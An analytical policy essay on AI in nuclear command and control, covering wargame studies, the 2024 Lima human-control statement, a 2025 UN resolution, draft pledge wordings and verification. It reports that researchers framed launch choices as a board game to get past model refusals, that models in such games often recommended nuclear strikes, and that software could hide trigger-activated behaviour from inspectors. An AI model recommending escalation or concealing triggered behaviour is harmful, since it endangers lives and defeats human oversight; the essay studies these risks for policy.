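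Touchent presented the choice as a move in an academic board game, because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Since the models were playing a game they were told to win, their high launch rates do not show what they would recommend to a real general.

No country is known to let a language model decide on a launch, and none of these studies tested a system that a military uses. A real system would have its own instructions, documents and safeguards, and the developers have since released newer models. Payne's 95 percent therefore doesn't show that an AI adviser would push a president towards nuclear war. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses the alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI that followed such experiments.

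But the same uncertainty means that good results in a simulation would not prove a system safe. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that militaries should use these wargames to look for failures, and should not base plans on them without a safety case that others can audit. That seems right, because a model that gives a thousand restrained answers might still recommend a nuclear strike after a small change in wording, and a single such run is enough to reveal a problem.

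### How AI could lower the risk

Even without AI, people make mistakes, sometimes by rejecting correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues point out that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under stress. A rule that people should always be able to override software would not have prevented the shootdown.

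AI could also have helped with the earlier false alarms. A program that compared NORAD's displays with the raw satellite data, as people did in 1979, might have exposed the training tape in seconds. Another that looked for odd readings might have found the faulty chip. Neither program would need to judge Soviet intentions or recommend a response.

Peters (2026) goes further in the opinion piece *AI in the nuclear fight?*, arguing that AI could help leaders understand how a crisis might escalate, as long as people still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The inconsistent answers in the 2026 experiments are a reason for caution about this use. The case for better warning data is stronger because engineers can test part of it, for example on recordings of past launches and known false alarms.

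In the worked example, cutting false alarms tenfold raised the chance that an alarm was real from 1 to 9 percent. Most alarms would still be false, but a false alarm would occur about every 27 years instead of every three, so leaders would have far fewer chances to make a fatal mistake.

If engineers reduce false alarms simply by making the system less sensitive, it will also miss more real attacks. It might detect 90 of 100 attacks, for example, instead of 99. A government with a policy of launch under attack might refuse to accept the lower detection rate, while one that relied on its submarines could accept it more easily.

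AI would be safest in warning systems as an extra check that works from separate data and can raise doubts about an alarm but cannot confirm an attack on its own. Officers would still need practice with false alarms, including convincing ones. Opponents and supporters of AI in nuclear command could both accept much of this, but there is little public evidence for either side. None of the three governments publishes current false alarm rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether newer software has made their warning systems better or worse.

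## Wording a promise of human control

Most of these dangers arise before a leader decides anything, but the promise China and the United States made in Lima in 2024 covers only the decision. Officials preparing for Shenzhen could repeat that promise and add Russia, or write one that also covers the warning, the advice and the launch.

### From the 2022 pledge to Lima

In January 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons." The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the versions that governments have since published. Britain published the first in June 2022, promising to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used in its strategic systems.

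In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised, in a working paper for the Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference, to maintain "human control and involvement" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. That wording covers the warnings and briefings that inform a decision and the launch crews who execute it. In October the Biden administration put almost the same words into its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, and added that a human would also be "in the loop" for decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

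The US wanted China to make a similar promise. The press expected an agreement from Biden and Xi in November 2023, but the South China Morning Post later reported that it had collapsed at the last moment, leaving only a plan for talks on AI. *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reports that in early May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, invited China and Russia to match the three allies' promise.

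The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint text. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions. That September, at a conference on military AI in South Korea, the United States, Britain and France endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the 2022 promise. China attended but did not endorse the document.

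Two months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi met at the APEC summit in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China thus accepted a promise about the decision shortly after declining one that also covered informing and executing it. The narrower scope probably helped, and China may also have preferred a sentence agreed between two leaders to a document that US allies had already endorsed.

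### Two governments, two accounts

Biden and Xi signed nothing in Lima. The American wording on human control comes from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that Beijing's own summary of the meeting echoed the point. The table compares the two governments' wordings and includes what each has published on its own since.

| | United States | China |
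|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both presidents affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | An official summary made the same point |
| Later wording | National report, May 2026: a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | White paper, November 2025: humans take "the ultimate responsibility," and "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |

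The risk of separate accounts is that each government can later say it agreed only to its own words, but neither seems to have done so here. A year later, the United Nations passed a resolution that attributed the same English phrase to both countries, and China did not vote against it.

The later wordings differ much more. The sentence in China's white paper covers weapons in general, without singling out nuclear ones. Its stated purpose is "to prevent unauthorized actions," so it addresses machines that act without orders. A machine that misleads the person giving the orders would not violate it. "Responsibility" is also weaker than "control," since a commander can be responsible for a system that acted on its own. The American report covers the advice a president receives, which the Lima wording and the white paper do not.

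### Reading the Lima sentence

The promise came from "the two leaders," one of whom left office nine weeks later. A political declaration does not formally expire when a president leaves office, but a successor can ignore it with few consequences. The sentence also contains no instructions for the organizations that would have to apply it, such as US Strategic Command or China's missile forces.

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need" for human control, which is weaker than saying that their governments would keep it. The United States, Britain and France had made that stronger commitment in 2022. The difference matters less than it might seem, because under either wording a government would find it embarrassing to announce an automated launch system but could still build one in secret.

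"Maintain" implies that human control already exists. Neither government had to change anything, and neither described what it was maintaining. If either had already automated part of its launch procedure by 2024, it could claim to be maintaining whatever human role was left. The word does rule out reducing human control below its 2024 level, whatever that was, which was probably all the negotiators wanted.

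"Human control" has no agreed definition. Since 2012 the Pentagon has described a human as "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorize its targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it doesn't need their approval to act. The Lima wording would fit either arrangement. If a system launched missiles unless the president canceled within two minutes, the president would have some control, but the missiles would still launch if the order to cancel didn't get through.

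The words "the decision to use" limit the promise most. In Blair's schedule, they cover the president's choice at minute 17. They don't cover putting forces on alert, moving launchers out of their garrisons or loading targets, though each of these steps could make the other side think an attack was coming. The wording also leaves open when a leader must decide. A leader might decide after an attack begins, or several days before it by switching on an automatic system.

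The sentence does not mention AI. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) added "not AI" in its headline, which is a fair reading because the White House printed the sentence between two others about AI. Leaving AI out is useful because a promise of "human control" alone applies equally to a language model and a switch from the 1980s, so governments can apply it without first agreeing on what counts as AI.

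The sentence does not cover the warnings, briefings and strike plans that software may prepare. It also allows a leader to give officers launch authority in advance, because officers are human. It does not require either country to report what it does or let anyone else inspect it.

The sentence also does not cover AI that one country uses against the other's command network. American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that such interference could leave a government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Either government could cause that crisis even if it kept perfect human control over its own weapons.

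The Lima statement was still valuable because China seldom accepts joint language on its nuclear forces, and the statement gave other governments wording they could quote and build on. They had done little with it by July 2026, when the Arms Control Association reported that the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations and were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

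### The United Nations vote

Mexico tried to get more detail through the UN General Assembly. It began consulting other governments in July 2025 and brought a draft to the Assembly's disarmament committee in October. The final text is resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

The resolution "demands" that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons," and to explain how they carry out those policies, as far as their security allows. The preamble takes note of the Lima statement and urges other countries to make similar ones. Like most General Assembly resolutions, this one is not binding, despite the word "demands."

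The text goes well beyond Lima because it covers whole systems and asks governments to put the principle into practice as well as affirm it. But UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Switzerland, which voted in favor, complained that the text did not address what human control specifically requires in the nuclear field.

The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi as opponents. According to the UN General Assembly's record, the full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. China abstained. Every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*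 (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

The United States, Britain and France opposed the resolution and explained their votes together in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They said the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated their own 2022 promise of human control almost word for word. They may have disliked the resolution's scope, because it demands control over entire systems while their promise covers only the actions they consider critical, but they did not give this reason.

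The Trump administration objected more broadly to international rules on AI. Discussing a second resolution, on military AI in general, the American delegation warned of "centralized control over a critical technology," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations reported that only five states opposed that resolution, including the United States and Russia. Britain and France did not oppose it, so their objection to Mexico's text was probably specific to nuclear weapons.

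Russia gave the fullest explanation of the three. Its delegate called the initiative premature and said it was counterproductive to separate AI from the rest of strategic stability, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the debate. Russia wanted these discussions to be held mainly among nuclear-armed states. It also argued that governments had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control," and that any commitment using those terms would be speculative and open to varied interpretations.

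The objection about definitions is fair. India, which abstained, also cited a lack of common understanding, and the Lima sentence shows how widely an undefined term can be interpreted. But governments could answer the objection by writing definitions, and Russia proposed none.

In the same meeting, China spoke against a Japanese draft on disarmament but did not explain its position on Mexico's. It insisted that countries should adopt transparency measures voluntarily and according to their own conditions. A request to publish nuclear doctrine would be hard to reconcile with that view, which may be why China abstained on Mexico's resolution even though the text praised China's own statement.

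Mexico's resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026, so the three governments were due to consider it again in the same autumn as the Shenzhen summit.

### Positions by November 2026

The Trump administration had reaffirmed the principle of human control at least twice, in its October 2025 explanation at the UN and in its national report to the Nonproliferation Treaty conference in spring 2026. Both passages use wording close to the 2022 texts, and neither mentions Lima or China. The administration had therefore kept a broader promise than the one Biden made with Xi, but had not publicly adopted Biden's wording.

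The 2026 wording differs slightly from Biden's 2022 policy, which required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report replaces that phrase with "in all cases." The change removes the word "critical," which had let the Pentagon decide which actions counted, but it also removes the explicit requirement that a person take part in each action. One officer who read the final briefing could arguably be the human in the loop for "informing" the president, even if software did everything before that.

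Congress added its own statement in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, about five weeks after Lima. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions, meaning that people must act before a weapon launches. The provision permits AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement from the AI policy group Encode. However, "should not" is a mild instruction, and a later Congress could repeal the provision.

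The Pentagon was not planning to set out its policy in more detail. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, told senators that he did not expect a new Nuclear Posture Review and thought the declaratory policy from Trump's first term was "very good," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The American position therefore rests on one section of a law and a few sentences in diplomatic documents.

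China's position had hardly changed since 2024. It rested on the Lima statement and the white paper, and China had not said publicly whether human control applied to its growing warning system. By then, India and Pakistan had also endorsed human control over nuclear decisions, so China's basic position was no longer unusual.

Russia had gone further toward promising human control than newspaper reports in November suggested. Its national report to the same treaty conference stated that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons and that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment" in the nuclear field. It called this approach "an absolute constant" despite technological progress. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article that translates the passage, found no earlier Russian statement of the kind and considered this one encouraging.

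This seems to conflict with the November report that Moscow had not openly backed the American and Chinese position. The South China Morning Post added that Russia refused obligations that would limit its military's freedom of action. Both accounts can be true if Russia accepts the principle but does not want an obligation to other countries to uphold it. Its earlier behavior fits that explanation. In a comment to the UN on military AI, Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. It also said in its 2026 report that it would not pursue risk reduction through the group of five recognized nuclear powers.

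The table compares the wordings by the part of the launch process they cover.

| Text | Informing the decision | Making it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes, if the action is "critical" | Yes | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| Lima, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US law, 2024 | Permits AI in early warning | Assumes the president decides | Yes |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
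| China's white paper, 2025 | No | Not specifically | Yes, for "relevant" weapons |
| Russia's report, 2026 | Unclear | Yes, by the president | Unclear |
| US report, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After Shenzhen, US officials also described a new understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in major military decisions. Neither side explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and Russia was not part of it.

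### What a three-way text would have added

The proposal that journalists described in November 2026 was wider than Lima in some respects and less definite in others.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen agenda, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | China and the United States | China, Russia and the United States |
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in nuclear command and control, or in "critical weapon systems" |
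| Form | A sentence in each government's account | A possible commitment within a larger program on global governance |
| Status | Political, not legally binding | Unspecified |
| Follow-up | None on nuclear use | None reported, although working groups had met |

If the three leaders had repeated the Lima sentence, the main gain would have been Russia's agreement to the same wording as the United States and China. This would have mattered because a government that breaks a shared promise has to answer to the other two, whereas it can revise a description of its own practice in its next national report. Trump would also have personally endorsed a position that his administration had so far left to diplomats.

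By November each of the three governments had already written down some version of the principle, and the United States had promised more than the Lima statement required. A three-way text covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons could have done some harm if American officials had later treated it as replacing their broader promise, which also covered informing and executing that decision. A clause stating that existing commitments remained in force would have prevented this.

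A promise that covered "nuclear command and control" in the literal sense would have achieved more. It would have included the warning and the briefing, and so would have required something new of China and probably of Russia.

### Three possible wordings

The following drafts show how much depends on a few words. The shortest is close to what Biden and Xi affirmed:

> We affirm that a human being will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

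A middle version borrows the reach of the 2022 promise but says what people must do:

> Each government will keep humans in control of every decision to use nuclear weapons. People will assess each attack warning before it reaches the leader, check each option that software proposes, and carry out every launch order.

A demanding version adds rules on timing, independent information and follow-up:

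> The leader, or whoever has lawfully taken over the leader's authority, will decide on each use of nuclear weapons after the event that prompts it. No system will launch a weapon, or order a launch, because of a decision made in advance or because nobody has replied. The leader will know which parts of the briefing came from software, and will have at least one warning and one option that did not pass through the program recommending a launch. People will assess every warning and carry out every order. Within a year each government will tell the others how it meets these rules, and officials will meet annually to discuss them.

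Suppose a program reports an incoming attack at minute nine, lists three responses and recommends a strike. The leader asks one question and approves the strike two minutes later. This fully complies with the minimal text because a human made the decision, even if the report was a false alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off a cloud.

Under the middle text, a government has kept its promise if its officers assessed the warning and compared the options with existing plans, but not if they forwarded the program's output unread. Most real cases would fall in between. An officer who looks at an alert for eight seconds and presses "confirm" has assessed it in some sense, and the text does not define how much assessment is enough.

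The demanding text also permits approval in two minutes. But the leader would know that a program made the recommendation, and would have another option and a warning that reached the briefing separately. This would make a mistake easier to notice, though a frightened leader could still ignore the other option and the warning.

Negotiators might try to solve this by requiring a minimum time for deliberation. In Blair's schedule, the president has at most seven minutes to decide, so a ten-minute rule would in practice force the United States to give up launching its land-based missiles before enemy warheads arrive. There are good arguments for giving that up, but it would be a major change in nuclear strategy, and no government would accept it as a detail in a statement on AI.

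The second test is a system that a leader switches on in advance, say on a Monday during a crisis. On Thursday, sensors detect nuclear explosions, the system loses contact with the capital, and it launches without further human approval. The owner can argue that a human made the decision on Monday. A critic can reply that the human decided only what should happen if an attack came, and that the machine decided an attack had come. Both the minimal text and the Lima sentence support either reading.

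The middle text forbids this system because no one carried out the order. It would allow Russia's Perimeter as Hoffman describes it, because officers in a bunker still carry out the launch.

The demanding text would require that those officers be free to refuse to fire. Russia would comply if they had lawfully taken over the leader's authority and made the decision themselves. Standing orders to fire once certain lights came on would break the promise, because the officers would only be carrying out a decision someone had made in advance.

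| | Leader approves in two minutes | Automatic system switched on in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Allowed | Disputed |
| Middle | Allowed if staff assessed the warning and checked the options | Forbidden, unless people carry out the launch |
| Demanding | Allowed if the leader also had independent information | Forbidden, unless people with lawful authority decide after the attack |

The rule on timing would also cover some orders that involve no machine. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. If a letter orders retaliation, the prime minister has made that decision in advance. Britain did not take part in the Shenzhen talks, though Russia has long wanted it included in nuclear talks. Negotiators could exempt written orders to human commanders, but Russia would then ask why its bunker officers should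 not have the same exemption.

The United States already promises a human role in informing and executing the president's decisions, so it could probably have signed the middle version. China would have had to go beyond what it said in Lima and in the white paper. Russia's objections conflict with each other. It complains that terms such as "human control" are too vague for an international commitment, but a text precise enough to answer that complaint would limit what its forces may do.

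*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that AI may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear subjects. That seems right for the minimal version of the promise, but less so for the others.

Even with only a few weeks to negotiate, the three governments could have improved the minimal text with a short addition, so that it read, "A human being will make the decision to use nuclear weapons after the event that prompts it." The addition does not address bad advice or a hurried leader, but it makes clear that switching on a system in advance would not count as the human decision, and it needs no definition of AI. China and the United States, neither of which is known to have such a system, could have accepted it while giving up almost nothing. Russia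 would have had to say whether Perimeter complied.

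## How a promise about AI could be checked

If Russia had said that Perimeter complied with such a promise, the United States and China would have had no way to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as tools or processes that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Nuclear arms control has many such tools and processes, but most work by counting or measuring physical objects.

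### Why counting does not work

A long-range missile needs a factory, a transporter and a silo or submarine, and satellites can photograph most of these. Inspectors can visit and count the missiles. Under START I, the 1991 treaty between Washington and Moscow, they made hundreds of visits in the first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Building missiles is slow, so a count stays roughly right for months.

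An operator can copy a program in minutes, keep another version on a different machine, or replace the inspected version the same evening. Inspectors could record the program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and compare it a year later. A match would prove that the file was the same, but not that crews would use it in a crisis. A program can also behave well until a particular signal arrives. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to a logic bomb, malicious code that lies dormant until triggered.

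Even complete access to the software wouldn't be enough to check a promise of human control, because that control also depends on what people do. An inspector who had read every line of a warning program still wouldn't know whether the crew thinks about an alert before passing it on.

Researchers have worked out ways to verify agreements on AI in general, but many of these involve watching large data centers, which intelligence agencies can probably find. A program that checks infrared flashes for missile launches could run on a few servers in a bunker, which would be harder to find. Its owner would also have a reason to keep inspectors out, because anyone who learned how the program tells a missile from sunlight would know how to fool it.

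Fujimoto (2026) sees valuable precedents for military AI in the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including verification and confidence-building measures. Confidence-building measures, such as notices and hotlines, seem more useful here. They reassure the other side without proving compliance. The UN Secretary-General has asked an advisory board to review them during 2026 and 2027, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

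### From published doctrine to inspection

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University scored 31 arms control agreements on how intensively they verify compliance. Its six criteria include how deep inspectors' access goes, how independent the inspectors are and whether inspections start automatically. Most of the measures proposed for AI would score low on all three. The table lists the proposed measures roughly from least to most intrusive.

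| Measure | What it would show | What it would expose | How a party could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public doctrine | The rule a government is willing to defend in public | Almost nothing | Publish one rule and follow another |
| Exchanges on testing standards | Which failures its engineers look for | Which failures they have overlooked | Test one version and install another |
| Notice of incidents | That a system failed and staff noticed | How often its warnings are wrong | Say nothing |
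| Hotlines | That someone answers, and how quickly | Almost nothing | Lie, or leave the call unanswered |
| Joint exercises | How officers handle a false alarm | Training habits and reaction times | Send a rehearsed team |
| Demonstrations of procedure | Where people step in between warning and launch | Staffing and timing | Build a showroom |
| Technical inspection | What the inspected software did that day | Enough to deceive or attack it | Keep another copy elsewhere |

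*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues, recommends that nuclear-armed states issue national declarations on how they are integrating AI. This would be a bigger change for China than for the United States, which already publishes far more.

Published doctrine is weak evidence of practice, but other governments can ask about changes in it. For example, SIPRI (2026) noted that China's 2025 white paper did not repeat the Lima statement's explicit reference to nuclear weapons. A regular meeting would let American officials ask whether that was a retreat.

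Testing standards would reveal more. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends international validation protocols for AI-enabled weapons and a voluntary consortium of states to write them. For warning software, the three governments could agree to test every program on recordings of sunlight on clouds and on a simulated attack like the 1979 training tape, without sharing the results. They could also announce the date of their last fail-safe review, an internal search for ways a weapon might go off by mistake or without authority. Su and colleagues want such reviews to cover failures of AI models. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) adds that states should repeat them as the technology changes.

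The European Leadership Network also proposes dedicated procedures for communicating about AI incidents. An older model is Article 3 of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, which requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or show signs of interference, in a way that could risk nuclear war. China has no such agreement with the United States. The weakness of these procedures is that usually only the country whose system raised a false alarm knows about it. A government would be most likely to report one if the other side might already have seen its reaction, as when American bomber crews started their engines in June 1980.

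Su and colleagues cite the Moscow–Washington line of 1963 and a 2013 link between the two countries for cyber incidents as examples of hotlines. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, proposed in the South China Morning Post that the three powers use instant communication to prevent false alarms caused by AI. A call would be of limited use during an apparent attack, because it would take up part of the seven minutes a US president has to decide, and a government would deny attacking whether or not it had. A hotline is more valuable in the hours before, for example when a country's warning satellite suddenly stops transmitting and the country wants to know why.

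Officers from the three countries could play through a false alarm on invented software, to see when each would call the others without anyone revealing a real system. The European Leadership Network favors a more modest step, advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Su and colleagues would also borrow from two agreements between Washington and Moscow, on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989), which regulate how forces behave rather than what they own. Such rules are easier to check than most because the other side's crews are there to see what happens.

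The Arms Control Association suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks," barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A host could feed a simulated attack into a mock-up and let visitors watch the software stop and wait for a person. This would show that the host could build a firebreak, but not whether it had installed one in its real systems.

Technical inspection is the only measure that could examine the software itself, but it is the least likely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Even where governments have a right to demand inspections, they may not use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections" of suspected violators, but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

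Incident notices and exercises seem the most useful of the measures that governments might realistically accept, because the other side can check at least some of what it is told against what it sees. Doctrine and hotlines are easier to agree on, but they depend almost entirely on trust.

### Notice of missile launches

On 11 November, the South China Morning Post mentioned launch notification as another possible subject for Shenzhen. Launch notification removes one cause of false alarms, though it doesn't directly involve AI. Other governments can also check whether a country is complying. American satellites, for example, would detect an unannounced launch almost at once.

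| Agreement | Parties | What they must announce |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | United States and Russia | Missile launches beyond their own borders |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | United States and Russia | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, at least 24 hours ahead |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | 145 countries, including the United States and Russia but not China | Ballistic missile and space launches, with no fixed notice period |
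| China–Russia agreement, 2009 | China and Russia | Ballistic missile and space launches, at least 24 hours ahead |

Under the 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow exchange notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they had set up for such messages a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association. The agreement did not expire with New START, though in February 2026 a Russian analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* urged both sides to continue the exchange. Zhou wrote in November that the two sides had such an arrangement.

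China and Russia signed their agreement on 13 October 2009 and extended it by ten years in December 2020, as China's State Council announced. It now runs until 16 December 2030, according to TASS. Either side could withhold a notice "in exceptional cases" during the agreement's first five years, and two notices a year during the next five.

Russia has binding agreements on missile launch warnings with both the United States and China, but the United States and China have none with each other. They did warn each other about individual missile tests in September and November 2024, which Zhou called a rare and welcome step. Zhou argued that a formal agreement between them would open the way to a single system for all three countries.

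The missing agreement mattered on 6 July 2026, when a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead from the South China Sea into the South Pacific. China had never before fired a submarine-launched missile into international waters. Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) says that China notified "relevant countries" in advance. *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) says that the missile flew about 7,300 kilometers and probably passed over part of the Philippines.

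The dispute was about how much warning China gave. In August, Victoria Nibarger, a State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that the countries China did notify had "only two hours' notice at best," according to *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). Rodgers and colleagues agree that the United States and Japan had only hours but report that Australia had about 23, so Nibarger's statement seems too broad. The South China Morning Post went further, writing that China had not notified other countries in the standard way, which readers could easily take to mean it gave no notice.

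China replied that it had informed the United States and others in advance. Its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, accused Washington of a "typical double standard," since American submarines test strategic missiles every year, according to China Daily's *China rejects US criticism over missile test notification* (2026). Her accusation doesn't address the US complaint, which was about the notice rather than the launch. China's claim to have given advance notice would be true whether it gave two hours or 24.

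It is less clear which rule China broke. Rodgers and colleagues write that members of the Hague Code must give at least 24 hours' notice. Liang (2026) reports in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* that the code contains no such standard, although its members have privately recommended one. China has not joined the code in any case. New Zealand also objected that the missile landed in the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone. ABC News' *China test-launches ballistic missile from submarine in the Pacific* reports that China has ratified the zone's protocols, which forbid nuclear tests there. But the missile carried a dummy warhead, so the launch was not a nuclear test.

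The stronger criticism is that China has accepted a 24-hour standard with Russia but did not extend it to the countries the missile flew towards. The Taipei Times (2025) reported from government documents that this also happened before China's 2024 test, when Australian officials heard only the evening before, without details, and Pacific island states heard nothing from Beijing.

On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of every ballistic missile test, including the type of missile, the launch area, the direction and the time window. These details have to reach the crews who watch the screens. China's navigation warnings for July covered a possible second launch, from the Bohai Sea over Japan, which never took place. If it had, a crew that knew only that "an activity" was coming could not have told the announced test from something else.

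Giving proper notice would have at least a small downside for China, although Rodgers and colleagues see "no downsides". Zhou points out that notices work only if the other side uses them to avoid a false alarm and not to help shoot the missile down, and fears that Golden Dome would destroy this understanding. The United States is unlikely to shoot down a test, but with a day's warning it could move ships and aircraft into position to study the missile. China's navigation warnings already make some of this possible, so the added disadvantage seems small compared with the risk that someone mistakes a test for an attack.

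### A ban on cyberattacks

The same newspaper report listed an agreement against cyberattacks as less likely but possible. Zhou proposed common standards for protecting nuclear command networks. A UN youth forum had gone further in October 2025 by recommending a pledge not to conduct any "cyber activities" against such networks, according to Youth4Disarmament.

The ban's scope would depend on whether it covered "attacks" or "activities". Suppose American technicians find foreign code on a server that carries missile warnings. Whoever put it there may want to read the data or to disable the system on the first day of a war, and the same access would allow both. A ban on attacks alone would still let spies break in and keep that access. Intelligence agencies would be very reluctant to accept a ban on all activities, because it would forbid spying too.

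Checking either version would be difficult. The victim might not discover the intrusion for years, and a third country could have left misleading traces. Even a government with good evidence might prefer to keep watching the code rather than complain, because a complaint would reveal that it had found the code and perhaps how.

Attackers would also need to know which systems to leave alone. India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear facilities every January under an agreement not to attack them, and Zhou wants the three powers to do something similar for nuclear sites. A list of command networks, however, would show an enemy where to look. Negotiators could instead name a function, such as missile warning, and protect the satellites and radars that provide it. But those satellites also serve conventional forces, so in a regional war China would have to spare equipment that was being used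 against it.

A ban would commit the three governments to more than another statement about human control would, and it would cover interference with command networks, which the Lima statement leaves out. But it would be much harder to check than launch notices.

### What an unverifiable promise is worth

The simplest argument against an unverifiable promise is that only governments that would have acted the same way without it will keep it. AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily in Lima because they were giving up nothing they wanted. Su and colleagues write, more cautiously, that without working definitions, accountability and technical benchmarks, a commitment to human control "may not offer meaningful safeguards."

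A promise could influence the many government officials who never meet the president. Software for a warning center begins as a list of requirements. If the government has promised that a person will assess every warning, an official can write that step into the contract, and removing it later will take time and money. Such an official might question the Pentagon's September request for software that could also run fully automatically. A military lawyer or a member of Congress could cite the promise too. If other governments learned of a violation, they could object that a specific promise had been broken.

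This works better in the United States, where contracts, hearings and leaks give outsiders many chances to notice a broken promise, than in China or Russia, where they would have far fewer. An unverifiable promise could therefore restrain Washington more than its rivals, which is a fair objection to relying on one where cheating would bring a large advantage. The objection is weaker for a promise not to automate a launch, because a government has its own reasons to keep it.

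A promise to limit weapons can have an effect even without verification. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for the Soviet Union eight days later. The two leaders signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, but both countries withdrew thousands of warheads.

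But both leaders wanted those withdrawals anyway, partly because the Soviet Union was falling apart and its weapons might have fallen into the wrong hands. They also named types of weapon, so commanders knew what to remove. American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promise, and nobody could settle the matter because neither side could inspect the other. Uncertainty about Russia's tactical weapons was still an obstacle to arms control in 2026.

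The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning about relying on a treaty without formal verification. It is binding, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its violation notorious. Secret software is more like a secret laboratory than a warhead on a ship, because it is small, easy to disguise and has innocent uses.

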